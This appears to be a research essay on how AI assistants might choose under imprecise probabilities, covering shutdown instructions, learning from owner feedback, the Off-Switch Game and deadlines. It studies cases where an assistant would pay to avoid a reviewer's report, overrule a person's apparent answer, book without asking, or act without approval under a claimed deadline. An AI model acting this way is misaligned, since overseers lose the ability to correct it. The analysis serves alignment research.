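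Benavoli and colleagues propose a solution with complete preferences. A simple version gives the AI a fixed bonus for obeying the current shutdown instruction. If the bonus is 100 and each tidied drive is worth 10, the AI obeys until disobedience would let it tidy eleven more drives. No finite bonus is large enough for an unlimited number of tasks, and an infinite one would make every obedient outcome infinitely good, so the AI couldn't rank its tasks. They therefore use a lexicographic utility, which ranks outcomes first by obedience and by the tasks only to break ties.

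An AI with these preferences prefers to obey the instruction, while Thornley's agent merely has no reason to give anything up to change when it is shut down. Benavoli and colleagues note that strict priorities are hard to apply to vaguer rules, because an AI that put "do not kill" above everything else might refuse to drive a car. A shutdown instruction is clearer, but its priority is difficult to learn from examples. If the data omit whether a person had ordered a shutdown, the AI will learn either always to prefer shutdown or always to prefer staying on. Benavoli and colleagues recommend building the priority in and learning only the preferences about tasks.

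## Learning from feedback with a set of priors

Asking the owner helps only if the assistant can learn from the answer. With some credal sets, the assistant learns nothing from feedback, and others give it a reason to avoid feedback.

### Updating every prior

The usual way to update a credal set is to apply Bayes' rule to each distribution in it and discard any that gave the evidence a probability of zero:

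$$\mathcal{P}_E = \{\, p(\cdot \mid E) : p \in \mathcal{P},\ p(E) > 0 \,\}.$$

Suppose $p$ ranges from 0.3 to 0.7, and the owner of the drive complains that the disk is nearly full. If this complaint is twice as likely from an owner who wants space, the odds of A double under every prior, and the interval becomes 0.46 to 0.82. Ten such independent complaints would multiply the odds by 1,024, and the interval would become 0.998 to 0.9996. The odds at the upper end are always about 5.4 times those at the lower end, but this makes little difference once both probabilities are close to 1.

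An interval from 0 to 1 doesn't narrow in this way. Priors of exactly 0 or 1 never change, whatever the owner says. Leaving out these two extremes doesn't help, because ten complaints raise a prior of one in a million only to about 0.001, and the set contains even lower priors. Philosophers call this *belief inertia*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it didn't trouble Walley, who thought that someone who claims to know nothing should expect a trivial answer, and who noted that learning works reasonably well with sets slightly narrower than the widest one. Others conclude that complete ignorance is never a legitimate starting point.

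The problem also affects methods that keep only a list of possible reward functions, since the list acts like the widest credal set. Such a method learns only by ruling out reward functions, so evidence that favours A without ruling any out has no effect on it.

Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model also starts with an interval from 0 to 1, but with $s = 2$ it narrows to 0.50–0.67 after six of ten owners say they want space. This interval is for the probability that the next owner drawn from a population wants space. Each prior has the weight of only two observations, so ten owners' answers outweigh it.

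Narrower sets can be inert too. Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance* that a set running from 0.1 to 0.9 never narrows if the priors at its ends are insensitive to the evidence. On the drive, complaints can't change a prior of 0.3 under which both kinds of owner complain equally often, or a similar prior of 0.7. An assistant that includes both can't narrow its interval any further than 0.3 to 0.7, even if complaints would change other priors in its set.

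### Feedback that widens the interval

Uncertainty about the feedback can also make an interval wider. Suppose A and B are equally likely, and a reviewer inspects the drive and reports which one is right. The report matches the truth with probability $r$, and the assistant knows only that $r$ is between 0 and 1. Each report has a probability of 1/2 whatever $r$ is, so by Bayes' rule, the probability of A is $r$ after a report of A and $1-r$ after a report of B. The assistant's probability for A therefore widens from exactly 0.5 to an interval from 0 to 1 after either report.

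This is *dilation*, which *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) defines as an inference becoming strictly less precise whatever the agent learns.

Now suppose the assistant can only delete the files, which is worth 10 under A and 0 under B, or archive them, which is worth 4.5 under both. Before the report, the expected value of Delete is 5, so gamma-maximin chooses it. After either report, the lower expectation of Delete is 0, so gamma-maximin chooses Archive. An assistant that foresees this expects 4.5 if it hears the reviewer and 5 if it doesn't, so it would give up as much as 0.5 in value to avoid hearing the reviewer.

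Randomizing between the two options doesn't help, because after either report any chance of deleting lowers the worst expected value. But if Keep were also available, an even mix of Delete and Keep would be worth 5 both before and after the report, so the assistant would have no reason to avoid the reviewer.

The loss can be much larger when the assistant starts out well informed. In an example from *When Ignorance is Bliss* (2014), an agent knows the probability of what it wants to predict, but not how a signal relates to it. After any signal, the probability could be anything, so tossing a coin gives the best worst-case result. If 90% of owners want space, deleting is worth 9. After a report from a reviewer of unknown reliability, an assistant choosing between Delete and Keep would toss a coin, which is worth 5. It would therefore accept a loss of up to 4 to avoid the report.

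Minimax regret gives the same result in this second case, but not in the first. When Delete and Archive are the only options and A and B are equally likely, the maximum regret after a report is 4.5 for deleting and 5.5 for archiving, so an assistant using this rule still deletes. Under maximality, the assistant loses nothing by listening to the report if it then deletes, but the rule also permits it to archive.

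The philosopher Roger White sees dilation as a sign that something is wrong with credal sets. He argues that if you know you will soon have an interval from 0 to 1 whatever you learn, you should have that interval now. But each prior in the set meets the usual form of this requirement, which is that your current probability should equal your expected later probability. For a given $r$, the later probability of A is equally likely to be $r$ or $1-r$, and these average to 0.5, its current probability.

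The two reports also leave the assistant with different sets, even though the intervals are the same. Priors under which the reviewer is reliable give A a high probability after a report of A and a low one after a report of B. If the assistant then learned that the reviewer is right 90% of the time, the probability of A would be 0.9 after a report of A and 0.1 after a report of B. The report is still useful, but only if the assistant can find out how reliable the reviewer is.

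A developer can prevent the problem by establishing that the reviewer is reliable enough. Deleting after a report of A and archiving after a report of B is worth $5r + 2.25$, which is more than 5 if $r$ is above 0.55. Knowing only that the reviewer does no worse than chance isn't enough, because at $r = 0.5$ this policy is worth 4.75.

Reviewers' reliability is hard to establish when nobody observes the correct value specification. Comparing reviewers isn't enough, because two independent reviewers who are each right 90% of the time will agree on 82% of drives, and so will two who are each right 10% of the time. As when inferring values from behaviour, the developer needs an assumption from outside the data, such as that people are right about values more often than not.

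### Planning before the report

The assistant does worse with the report because it makes a new choice after hearing it. It could instead choose a plan in advance that states what it will do after each possible report. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (Iskandar, 2026) defines the value of information using plans like this for medical decisions, where the unknowns are facts. Some of the available plans ignore the report, so having it can't lower the value of the best plan. The definition also applies to unknown values if the payoffs share a scale.

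| Plan | Value if reliability is *r* | Worst value |
|---|---|---|
| Delete after either report | 5 | 5 |
| Archive after either report | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Delete after A, archive after B | 5*r* + 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Archive after A, delete after B | 7.25 − 5*r* | 2.25 |

The best plan is to delete whatever the reviewer reports. The assistant then has no reason to give anything up to keep the reviewer from reporting, but it also gains nothing from the report.

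*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2014) uses two games against a bookie to explain the difference between planning and choosing afresh. In the first, the bookie chooses a distribution from the set before the agent moves, and updating on the signal isn't always the agent's best strategy. In the second, the bookie chooses after the signal. An assistant that updates and then applies gamma-maximin acts as if it were in the second game, where, after the report, the reviewer could turn out to be unreliable in whichever direction would hurt most. But a real reviewer's reliability doesn't change in response to their report, so the first game seems a better model.

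If the assistant applies gamma-maximin afresh after a report of A, it will still choose Archive, which departs from the plan. Philosophers use the term *resolute choice* for keeping to a plan that looked best in advance even when a later calculation favours something else. The infra-Bayesian update keeps the assistant to its plan, because what the plan would have earned after the other report counts towards the value of deleting. Deleting is then worth 5 for every $r$, while the worst value of archiving is 2.25. The drawback is that an assistant that always deletes ignores a reviewer who may be right.

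Credal sets can also make an assistant more eager to learn. In the original example with three options and $p$ between 0.3 and 0.7, if the owner will answer a question truthfully, the answer raises the value of the assistant's choice to 10. Without it, a precise Bayesian with a prior in this range would expect between 5 and 7, so the answer is worth between 3 and 5. A gamma-maximin assistant that can't randomize would archive for 4.5, so the answer is worth 5.5. Iskandar shows that information can be worth more under gamma-maximin than under any single prior in the set, and proves that perfect information never has negative value under gamma-maximin. The assistant therefore has reason to avoid feedback only when the feedback is imperfect.

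### Neth's criticism of the Off-Switch Game

The Off-Switch Game suggests that an AI system uncertain about what people want will let them overrule it. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that this depends on the strong assumptions that the AI maximizes expected utility, is certain that it will update by Bayes' rule, and has perfect access to people's actual preferences. He considers what happens without each assumption.

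An AI that doesn't maximize expected utility may not value learning. Neth mentions decision theories that give extra weight to bad outcomes and theories with imprecise credences. For imprecise credences, he relies on earlier research and gives no example of his own, but the reviewer case shows how the problem can arise. He concludes that developers who build such systems lose the guarantee that the systems will defer, but he doesn't predict that they will often refuse to listen. He also thinks developers may have good reasons to build them, since many people are averse to ambiguity and might want an AI that shares this attitude.

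The second assumption is a problem even for a precise Bayesian. Exact updating is NP-hard, and an AI is a physical system that could malfunction, so a sensible AI should assign some probability to updating incorrectly. According to Neth, any such probability, however small, makes refusing free information the best choice in some situation.

To examine the third, he uses an assistant, Rob, that is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90, so booking without asking is worth 40. If Alice's answer always matched her preference, asking would be worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Now suppose her answer is misleading with probability $\varepsilon$, whether because Rob mishears it or because she is deceiving herself. Asking and obeying is then worth

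$$0.9(1-\varepsilon)\times 45 - 0.1\,\varepsilon \times 5 = 40.5 - 41\varepsilon.$$

This falls below 40 when $\varepsilon$ exceeds about 1.2%, and Rob does better to book without asking.

Good's theorem still implies that Rob has no reason to refuse to listen to Alice, but it doesn't guarantee that she can stop the booking. If $\varepsilon$ is 2% and Alice appears to reject the hotel, Rob thinks there is a 16% chance that she wants it. Booking still has a positive expected value of about 2.8, so he books anyway. Learning her answer and then choosing is worth 40, the same as booking without asking, while obeying her answer is worth only about 39.7.

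Neth accepts that it looks reasonable for Rob to overrule an answer that is probably mistaken, if Rob's prior is reasonable. But the Off-Switch Game was supposed to make AI systems safe without requiring designers to specify people's preferences correctly, and Neth thinks a correct prior is presumably just as hard to specify. This seems the most important part of his argument. The threshold is less surprising, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already shown that human error can make deferral a bad choice.

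A credal set could make Rob less likely to defer if it reflects doubt about Alice's reliability, or more likely if it reflects doubt about the hotel. Suppose Rob is sure of the range from −10 to 90 but knows only that Alice's error rate $\varepsilon$ is between 0 and 5%. The worst-case expected value of deferring is then 38.45, below the 40 he expects from booking, so under gamma-maximin he books without asking. If he also considers it possible that the booking's value is evenly spread from −40 to 60, the worst-case expected value is 10 for booking and 16.7 for deferring, so he defers.

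In their signalling-game paper, Benavoli and colleagues defend the idea that uncertainty leads an AI to defer. They say they aim to improve on the models of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues and of Wängberg and colleagues, and they agree with Neth that errors by the person can make deferral a bad choice. They don't address his doubts about the assumptions that an AI maximizes expected utility and updates by Bayes' rule, since the AI in their model does both.

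It does bear on his concern that people might mislead an AI for strategic reasons. Benavoli and colleagues argue that a person has no incentive to deceive an AI that is trying to maximize her utility. They make an exception for a person who knows she is about to choose wrongly, because she might gain by misleading the AI to offset her mistake. Their argument covers only deliberate deception, and Alice might mislead Rob without meaning to.

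### Losing value over a series of choices

Under maximality, as section 2 showed, an assistant can switch from deleting with a list to keeping and then to plain deletion, losing 0.5. The philosopher Adam Elga made a similar argument prominent in 2010 with *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, someone offers you two bets in turn on a coin of unknown bias. The first loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the second wins 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails. Accepting either bet is incomparable with refusing it, so you may refuse both. But accepting both would have earned you 5 however the coin landed.

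The same thing can happen with unknown values. Suppose deleting one folder is worth 15 under A and −10 under B, and reorganizing a second folder is worth −10 under A and 15 under B. With $p$ between 0.3 and 0.7, each action has an expected value between −2.5 and 7.5. If the assistant considers each action separately, maximality lets it decline both, and gamma-maximin requires it to. Yet doing both would be worth 5 to the owner under either specification. By declining both, the assistant misses a sure gain, which is different from the sure loss produced by the switches between deleting and keeping.

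Elga concluded that rational agents shouldn't have imprecise credences, because no good rule for choosing with them requires accepting at least one of the two bets. Critics found a rule that does, and Elga acknowledged this in an erratum, but Bradley and Steele argue that the rule has counterintuitive results in other problems. They also defend rules that merely permit refusing both bets, and note that Elga's reasoning would also show that no two goods are ever incomparable, which seems too strong.

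An assistant that knows both folders are coming can plan for them together. Under every prior, "do neither" is worth 0 and "do both" is worth 5, so maximality rules out "do neither". An assistant using Gamma-maximin reaches the same result by working backwards, provided it counts the total payoff. It deletes the first folder because it can then guarantee a total of 5 by reorganizing the second.

Under maximality, the assistant also needs to be resolute, meaning that it sticks to its plan. Once it has deleted the first folder, reorganizing the second brings the total to exactly 5, while stopping leaves it between −2.5 and 7.5. Neither option is better under every prior, so if the assistant applied maximality again at this point, it could stop. Stopping would be a gamble on the owner's values that the plan was supposed to avoid.

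Planning doesn't help if the second folder comes as a surprise. Another approach is to let past choices restrict later ones. For example, the assistant could refuse any option that is worse under every prior than one it has already given up. After giving up the option of deleting the files with a list, it could keep the files but not switch to plain deletion. This prevents the loss of 0.5 without making Delete and Keep comparable.

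Peden and colleagues describe two difficulties with such rules. The first is that the agent has to remember its past choices, which a precise Bayesian doesn't need to do to avoid sure losses. An assistant could keep a log, though this is harder if several copies of it work for the same owner. The second comes from the economist Peter Hammond. If the agent cares about how its choices fit together, it could include this in its preferences over outcomes, and Hammond has further arguments that lead from there towards standard Bayesianism. Peden and colleagues allow that defenders of these rules might resist one of his steps, but think the defenders should say which.

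### Betting on a coin

Theoretical arguments about sure losses don't show how well an agent does in ordinary cases. In *A comparison of imprecise Bayesianism and Dempster–Shafer theory for automated decisions*, Radzvilas, Peden and colleagues (2024) tested performance in such cases with simulated players who bet on a coin of unknown bias. In each game, a player watches four tosses and can then bet on the fifth at a random price $\delta$ between 0 and 1. A bet on heads wins $1-\delta$ or loses $\delta$, a bet on tails wins $\delta$ or loses $1-\delta$, and abstaining pays nothing. Players remember all earlier tosses. Radzvilas and colleagues ran 1,000 tests of 1,000 games for each of five chances of heads: 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.

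The precise Bayesian, whom they call Stan, starts with a uniform distribution over the coin's possible biases. After $h$ heads in $n$ tosses, Stan's probability of heads is $(h+1)/(n+2)$. The imprecise players have a set of priors that all carry the weight of 100 imaginary tosses, with the number of imaginary heads running from 1 to 99. Their interval is therefore

$$\frac{h+1}{n+100} \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{h+99}{n+100}.$$

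After 24 heads in 25 tosses, Stan's probability of heads is 0.93, while the imprecise players' interval is 0.20 to 0.98. The table shows what each player chooses at that point when the price is 0.55. It also shows each player's average choices over 1,000 games in which the chance of heads was 0.9.

| Player | Choice after 24 heads in 25 | Bets on heads | Bets on tails | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
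| Stan | Heads | 899 | 101 | 0 |
| Optimist (Hurwicz, 3/4 weight on the best case) | Heads | 869 | 131 | 0 |
| Minimax regret | Abstain | 856 | 119 | 25 |
| Pessimist (Hurwicz, 3/4 weight on the worst case) | Abstain | 850 | 112 | 38 |
| MaxEnt (uses the probability nearest to 0.5) | Tails | 835 | 165 | 0 |
| Gamma-maximin | Abstain | 830 | 93 | 77 |

Optimist earned the most of the imprecise players and gamma-maximin the least. Interval dominance, with ties broken at random, did about as badly as gamma-maximin. None of them outperformed Stan overall. The cautious players didn't have net losses less often than Stan either, although minimax regret and Pessimist came close.

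Radzvilas and colleagues call this problem the *Ambiguity Dilemma*. A wider set of priors represents ignorance about the coin better, but a player who uses one takes longer to learn and makes worse bets in the meantime.

It is less clear how much of the disadvantage comes from imprecision itself. If the interval runs from $l$ to $u$, Optimist scores heads at $\tfrac34 u + \tfrac14 l - \delta$ and tails at $\delta - \tfrac14 u - \tfrac34 l$, so it bets on heads when $\delta$ is below the midpoint of the interval and on tails when it is above. The midpoint is $(h+50)/(n+100)$, the probability that a precise Bayesian would have after starting with 50 imaginary heads and 50 imaginary tails. Optimist, the best imprecise player, therefore makes the same bets as a precise Bayesian with a strong prior belief that the coin is nearly fair. Its disadvantage against Stan comes from the weight of that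 prior, so a test in which most coins were nearly fair would have favoured it.

The weight also explains why gamma-maximin abstains so often. It abstains when the price falls inside its interval, whose width is $98/(n+100)$. Over 1,000 games these widths add up to about 77, which matches the simulation. With Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model and $s = 2$, the width would be $2/(n+2)$, and gamma-maximin would abstain in only about three games, even though its interval for the first toss would run from 0 to 1. Peden and colleagues accept that faster-learning sets would perform better, but argue that these sets represent the player's ignorance less well. For instance, even in a fairly wide set, every prior can assign probability zero to an endless series of heads.

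### Other ways to update

Changing the update rule, one possible remedy for slow learning, did not detectably improve earnings under any decision rule in the tests by Radzvilas and colleagues. The alternative they tested was Dempster–Shafer theory, which represents uncertainty with lower and upper degrees of support and has its own way of combining evidence. It gave slightly narrower intervals (0.21 to 0.98 after 24 heads in 25 tosses).

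A rule called Alpha Cut also discards priors that predicted the evidence badly. It removes any prior that gave the evidence less than $\alpha$ times the probability given by the best-predicting prior in the set. An agent using it can learn even when it starts with an interval of 0 to 1. Peden and colleagues tested it in 2025 on the same betting task, with $\alpha = 0.75$ and the Optimist decision rule, and found no statistically significant improvement over ordinary updating. A variant that favours whichever side of the coin has come up more often caught up with Stan when the coin was heavily biased, but did worse at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7.

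They also found that an agent using Alpha Cut can draw a strong conclusion from little evidence and then stop learning. With $\alpha = 0.75$, a single toss that lands heads rules out a fair coin. An agent that starts with an interval of 0 to 1 and sees only heads moves to 0.75–1 after the first toss and is still there after 200. The rule can also lead an agent to accept bets at a single moment that together guarantee a loss. After three heads and one tail, the agent's interval is about 0.74 to 0.98 for heads and 0.72 to 0.96 for tails. It would pay 0.6 for a ticket on each, or 1.2 in total, but only one ticket can pay out, and it pays 1.

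Alpha Cut doesn't prevent dilation in the reviewer example when A and B are equally likely, because every prior gives each report a probability of 1/2 and the rule removes none of them. If 90% of owners want space, the rule removes too many. A report of A eliminates the priors on which the reviewer is often wrong, and a report of B eliminates those on which the reviewer is often right. With $\alpha = 0.75$, the probability of A rises from 0.9 to between 0.96 and 1 after either report. An assistant using gamma-maximin could sell a claim that pays 10 only if A is true for 9.1 before the report and buy it back for 9.5 afterwards, losing 0.4 for certain.

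The most successful alternative is Calibration, which builds on the philosopher Henry Kyburg's work. In the betting task, it replaces priors with a confidence interval for the coin's bias, which excludes biases that make the observed tosses too unlikely. After one toss that lands heads, the interval with a significance level of 0.5 runs from 0.25 to 1, so a fair coin remains possible. In a 2023 study, Peden and colleagues report that Calibration with this level and the Optimist rule matched Stan, even though Calibration started with an interval of 0 to 1. They explain that the two players make very similar choices, so the successful imprecise player again acts much like a precise one. Calibration can also lead to sure losses over a series of choices, and 0.5 is far higher than the significance levels scientists use.

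In all of these simulations, the players face unknown chances, not unknown values. They know what each bet pays and see how every toss lands. The nearest equivalent for the shared drive is estimating what proportion of owners want space when every owner answers truthfully. The results don't show how well an assistant would learn from a reviewer of unknown reliability, where more reports might never narrow its interval. The simulations also don't test whether an agent would refuse feedback, because the players see the tosses whether they want to or not.

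## Deciding before a deadline

Time pressure affects an assistant's choice in three ways. The assistant has less time to compute the expected values that its rule requires, which is the only one of the three problems that a faster computer would ease. Waiting for the owner's reply does more harm, because the disk is filling up or staff can't work. And when options are incomparable, there may be no time to collect evidence that would settle the choice, or for a divided owner to make up her mind.

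### What a reply is worth

Suppose the owner of the shared drive has settled values and answers truthfully, but waiting for the answer lowers the value of the result by $c$ under either specification. Asking is worth $10 - c$. A precise Bayesian with a prior of 0.6 expects 6 from deleting the files immediately, so it asks only if $c$ is below 4. A gamma-maximin assistant that doesn't randomize would otherwise archive the files, which it values at 4.5, so it asks if $c$ is below 5.5. Minimax regret gives the same threshold, because when $c$ is above 3, asking has a maximum regret of $c - 3$ and archiving has a maximum regret of 2.5.

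Under maximality, the assistant must ask only if asking is better than every alternative under every prior. With $p$ between 0.3 and 0.7, Delete and Keep can each be worth up to 7, so $c$ must be below 3. When $c$ is between 3 and 5.5, the assistant may ask, delete or keep. Above 5.5, it may no longer ask, because Archive is better under every prior. Under E-admissibility, the assistant may no longer ask once $c$ passes 5, because the better of Delete and Keep is worth at least 5 under every prior.

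To turn these costs into minutes, suppose staff can't save new files until the assistant finishes, and each minute of this costs 0.1.

| Rule | Asks if *c* is below | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|
| Single prior of 0.5 | 5 | 50 minutes |
| Single prior of 0.6 | 4 | 40 minutes |
| Gamma-maximin or minimax regret, no coin | 5.5 | 55 minutes |
| Gamma-maximin or minimax regret, coin allowed | 5 | 50 minutes |
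| Maximality, no coin | 3 (must ask), 5.5 (may ask) | 30 or 55 minutes |
| E-admissibility, no coin | 3 (must ask), 5 (may ask) | 30 or 50 minutes |

Gamma-maximin waits longest here because its alternative to waiting has the lowest value. If $c$ is 5.2, an agent using this rule asks and gets 4.8, although under every prior in the set either Delete or Keep is worth at least 5. The E-admissibility figures are the lowest and highest thresholds of the precise Bayesians whose priors are in the set. Between 30 and 50 minutes, these Bayesians disagree about whether to wait, and maximality permits either choice.

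A hurried owner may also answer wrongly. If the answer is right 90% of the time, asking and obeying is worth $9 - c$, so every threshold in the table falls by 1. This chance of error reduces the value of asking by as much as ten minutes of waiting does.

The AI may also not know how much the owner minds waiting. Suppose a delay lowers the value of the outcome by 6 if the owner wants space and by nothing if the owner wants records. If $p$ is the probability that the owner wants space, asking is worth $10 - 6p$, which is more than Delete's $10p$ only if $p$ is below 0.625. A precise Bayesian with a prior of 0.6 asks, and one with a prior of 0.7 deletes. With the interval from 0.3 to 0.7 as the prior, maximality permits both asking and deleting.

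The assistant can ask the owner and wait for a limited time, instead of acting at once or waiting indefinitely. Suppose the owner is at their desk half the time and replies within five minutes, and is otherwise away until the next day. The assistant can wait five minutes, which reduces the value of the outcome by at most 0.5, and then fall back on an option worth $F$ if there is no reply. This plan is worth at least $0.5 \times 10 + 0.5F - 0.5$, which is more than $F$ whenever $F$ is below 9. No immediate option is worth more than 7 under any prior in the set, so maximality requires the assistant to ask first. Maximality doesn't determine what the assistant should do if nobody replies.

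### The cost of a message

In the signalling game described earlier, Benavoli and colleagues first assume that messages carry no penalty, and then add one proportional to their length. The person has already incurred the penalty for the message that taught the AI her preferences, so it is the same whatever the AI does next. Only the penalty for the extra message needed to answer a request to defer affects the AI's choice.

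If sending a message loses no utility, an AI that is certain of the person's utility is indifferent between deferring to a person who makes no errors and taking the better action itself. It never defers if the message loses any utility. An uncertain AI defers only if deferring is better than both acting and doing nothing by at least the utility it expects to lose by sending the extra message.

That margin can be very small. Suppose the person makes no errors and the AI believes its proposed act is better than the status quo by 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 2. Deferring is worth about 1.40, so the AI will defer unless doing so loses more than about 0.40. With a standard deviation of 0.5, deferring is worth only 1.004, and a loss of 0.01 from deferring would make the AI act alone.

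The paper uses a single prior and doesn't discuss what this implies for credal sets. If an AI's credal set contains both of those priors, deferring to an error-free person is best under each of them when deferral is free. When deferral has a cost of 0.1, deferring is best under one prior and acting is best under the other, so maximality permits either.

Benavoli and colleagues conclude that a person who values her supervisory role shouldn't penalize messages. This is good advice if the penalty reflects her annoyance at being interrupted, but if it reflects the harm from a delay when a disk is full, she can't choose to remove it. Limited time can also make her choices more random, as they note using the example of chess. If the standard deviation of her errors rises from 1 to 3, the value of deferring in the first example (where the AI's own uncertainty is 2) falls from about 1.26 to 0.92.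 The AI then does better by acting than by deferring, even if messages carry no penalty.

Their suggested formula makes the penalty for asking a question proportional to the absolute value of the status quo, so adding a constant to every utility changes the penalty. If the status quo is worth 0, there is no penalty at all. A penalty per minute, set by the developer or the owner, avoids this problem, although it still has to be on the same scale as the utilities.

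### When nobody answers

Suppose the deadline arrives and the owner hasn't replied. If $p$ is between 0.3 and 0.7, four simple fallbacks compare as follows:

| Fallback | Expected value | Chance of deleting the files |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed safe default (Archive) | 4.5 | 0 |
| Random pick from the maximal options | 4.83 | 1/3 |
| Random pick from the E-admissible options | 5 | 1/2 |
| Best guess (Delete) | 3 to 7 | 1 |

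Each of the two random picks has the same expected value under every prior, because it chooses Delete and Keep equally often. Picking from the maximal options is slightly worse because they include Archive. The value of a random pick depends on which options the filter leaves. With the useless notifications from the section on unranked options, interval dominance would leave four options, and a random pick from those could be worth as little as 4.13.

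The best guess is better than a coin toss whenever $p$ is above 0.5. If the developer's past guesses have been right more often than not, refusing to use them wastes information, as a defender of the single prior would expect. But if the guess is wrong, it is likely to be wrong for many owners at once. With $p$ at 0.3, deleting the files on a thousand drives destroys records that about 700 owners wanted to keep, whereas tossing a coin for each drive does this to about 350 owners.

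I think the table undervalues Archive, because the owner can still choose when they return. Suppose the assistant can then finish the job, which brings the total value of archiving to 8 under either specification. Deleted files are gone, and keeping everything has let the disk fill up, so suppose those options are still worth at most 7. Archive is then better under every prior, so every rule chooses it. A developer looking for a safe default should therefore ask which options leave the owner a choice later, and include the value of that choice in the payoffs.

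Doing nothing, often the obvious default, isn't always safe. In the section on gamma-maximin, leaving the drive untouched was worth 0 under A and 6 under B. Suppose a payroll run starts in ten minutes and will fail if the disk is full. Compressing or reorganizing the files would take hours, so the assistant can only delete them or leave them alone. If the payroll failure reduces the value of leaving them alone by more than 1.2 under both specifications, deleting is better under every prior in the assistant's set, from 0.3 to 0.7. An assistant with a rule to do nothing when unsure would still choose the worse option.

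Sometimes a small reversible action can postpone the deadline. Moving some files to another disk might free enough space for an hour, giving the assistant time to try to reach the owner. If the move lowers the payoff by 1 and the owner replies within 20 minutes, lowering it by another 2, the result is worth 7, which is at least as good as deleting or keeping under any prior in the set.

### Slow chains of command

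If three managers must approve a deletion and each takes 20 minutes, the loss from waiting is 6, and an assistant using any of the rules in the first table would act without asking. *Hard cases for AI behavioural design* (Davidson, 2026) lists four cases in which mechanisms for deferring to people fail: a slow chain of command, an unclear chain of command, a compromised authority, and orders that conflict with what the people giving them actually want.

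Military systems are the usual example. An article in War Room (2026), the online journal of the US Army War College, predicts that AI-enabled combat will become faster and more complex, that human decision-makers will have less control over timing, and that human delays will severely degrade the performance of fast systems. If so, $c$ would be high for every question, and an AI that weighs $c$ when deciding whether to ask would rarely ask.

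But a deadline justifies acting alone only when the loss from delay is larger than the expected loss from a mistake. In this setting a mistaken action may be much worse than deleting someone's records, which makes an answer worth more. Suppose the wrong action is worth −90 instead of 0. With $p$ at 0.6, acting on the best guess is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 90 = −30, so waiting is better unless the loss from delay is more than 40.

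The people in charge can also answer some questions before there is a deadline, when asking is easy. The owner of the drive could tell the assistant what to delete if the disk fills up. An army or a hospital can authorize certain actions in advance and forbid others. This works only for emergencies that someone has foreseen, and the owner's values may have changed by the time the instruction applies.

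A company may set a deadline to speed up its work, and could relax it if the assistant needed more time. Someone who wants the assistant to act without its owner's approval could also invent a deadline. In the payroll example, a false message about the payroll run would be enough to make every prior favour deletion. The assistant should therefore check a claimed deadline before relying on it, particularly when the claim would justify an irreversible action.

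### How long the calculations take

An assistant with a deadline needs a decision rule it can compute in time. Troffaes counted the calculations that several of the rules need for $n$ options. Most are lower or upper expectations, and each of these is roughly a linear program whose size depends on the number of specifications and the number of judgments that define the credal set.

| Rule | Calculations for *n* options | With 20 options |
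|---|---|---|
| Gamma-maximin, no randomizing | *n* lower expectations | 20 |
| Interval dominance | 2*n* lower and upper expectations | 40 |
| Maximality | *n*² − *n* pairwise comparisons | 380 |
| Minimax regret, no randomizing | *n*² − *n* pairwise comparisons | 380 |
| E-admissibility | *n* larger linear programs | 20 |
| E-admissibility with randomizing | up to *n*! linear programs | up to 2.4 × 10¹⁸ |

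The figures for gamma-maximin and minimax regret follow from their definitions. A precise Bayesian needs to compute only $n$ expected values, each a simple sum.

The differences in computing time are unimportant when an assistant chooses among three options, but they matter when it chooses among plans that combine many such choices. If an assistant can delete, keep or archive each of ten folders, it has 59,049 possible plans. Maximality then requires about 3.5 billion comparisons, which take nearly an hour at a million per second. Interval dominance requires about 118,000 calculations, which take about an eighth of a second at the same rate.

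Troffaes therefore suggests using interval dominance as a first filter. It never rejects an option that maximality or E-admissibility would keep, so the assistant can apply the slower rule to the options that remain. If 500 plans remain, maximality takes only another 249,500 comparisons. The filter helps less with long sequences of actions, because interval dominance is incompatible with dynamic programming, which makes many such problems manageable by working backwards one step at a time.

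The effect of running out of time depends on which part of the calculation is unfinished. Under maximality, each completed comparison can only reject a non-maximal option, so the assistant is left with all the maximal options and perhaps some others. An unfinished search for the worst prior is more dangerous because any error overestimates the lower expectation, which defeats the purpose of a cautious rule. For example, a gamma-maximin assistant that has checked only $p = 0.7$ would put the lower expectation of Delete at 7 when it is really 3.

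The credal set may also be too large to search. If an owner's values depend on three independent yes-or-no questions and the assistant has a probability interval for each, there are eight combinations of endpoints to consider. With 30 questions, there are more than a billion. A credal network describes a large set compactly. It shows which variables depend directly on which others, as a Bayesian network does, but has credal sets in place of exact probabilities. Updating a credal network is still NP-hard, as it is for Bayesian networks, which are a special case.

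A precise Bayesian also has to approximate, but simulations by Benavoli and colleagues suggest it may lose little by using a low-compute method, provided the method represents uncertainty.

### A few priors in place of many

An assistant could save time by replacing its credal set with a short list of priors. *Finite Approximations to Coherent Choice* (Troffaes, 2009) shows how much error this can cause under E-admissibility, without requiring the set to be convex.

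Suppose the assistant replaces the interval from 0.3 to 0.7 with nine priors spaced 0.05 apart, from 0.30 to 0.70. Every $p$ in the interval is within 0.025 of one of them. The corresponding probability of B also differs by at most 0.025, so the total difference is at most 0.05. Troffaes proved that if an option is best under some prior in the full set, then under some prior on the list its expected payoff falls short of the best option's by at most twice that difference times the payoff range. The payoffs on the drive range over 10 units, so the shortfall is at most 1 unit.

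The list becomes unmanageable as the number of specifications grows. If the total difference must stay within 0.1, his upper bound on the number of priors is about 13,000 for four specifications and about 6 billion for eight. Halving the permitted difference has a smaller effect, raising the bound for four specifications to about 95,000.

If there are infinitely many possible reward functions, the assistant first has to group together those that give each option similar payoffs. For payoffs accurate to a tenth of each option's range, two options require at most 121 groups, but eight could require about 214 million. No computer could list the priors over that many groups. Troffaes accepts that approximating a credal set may not always be practical.

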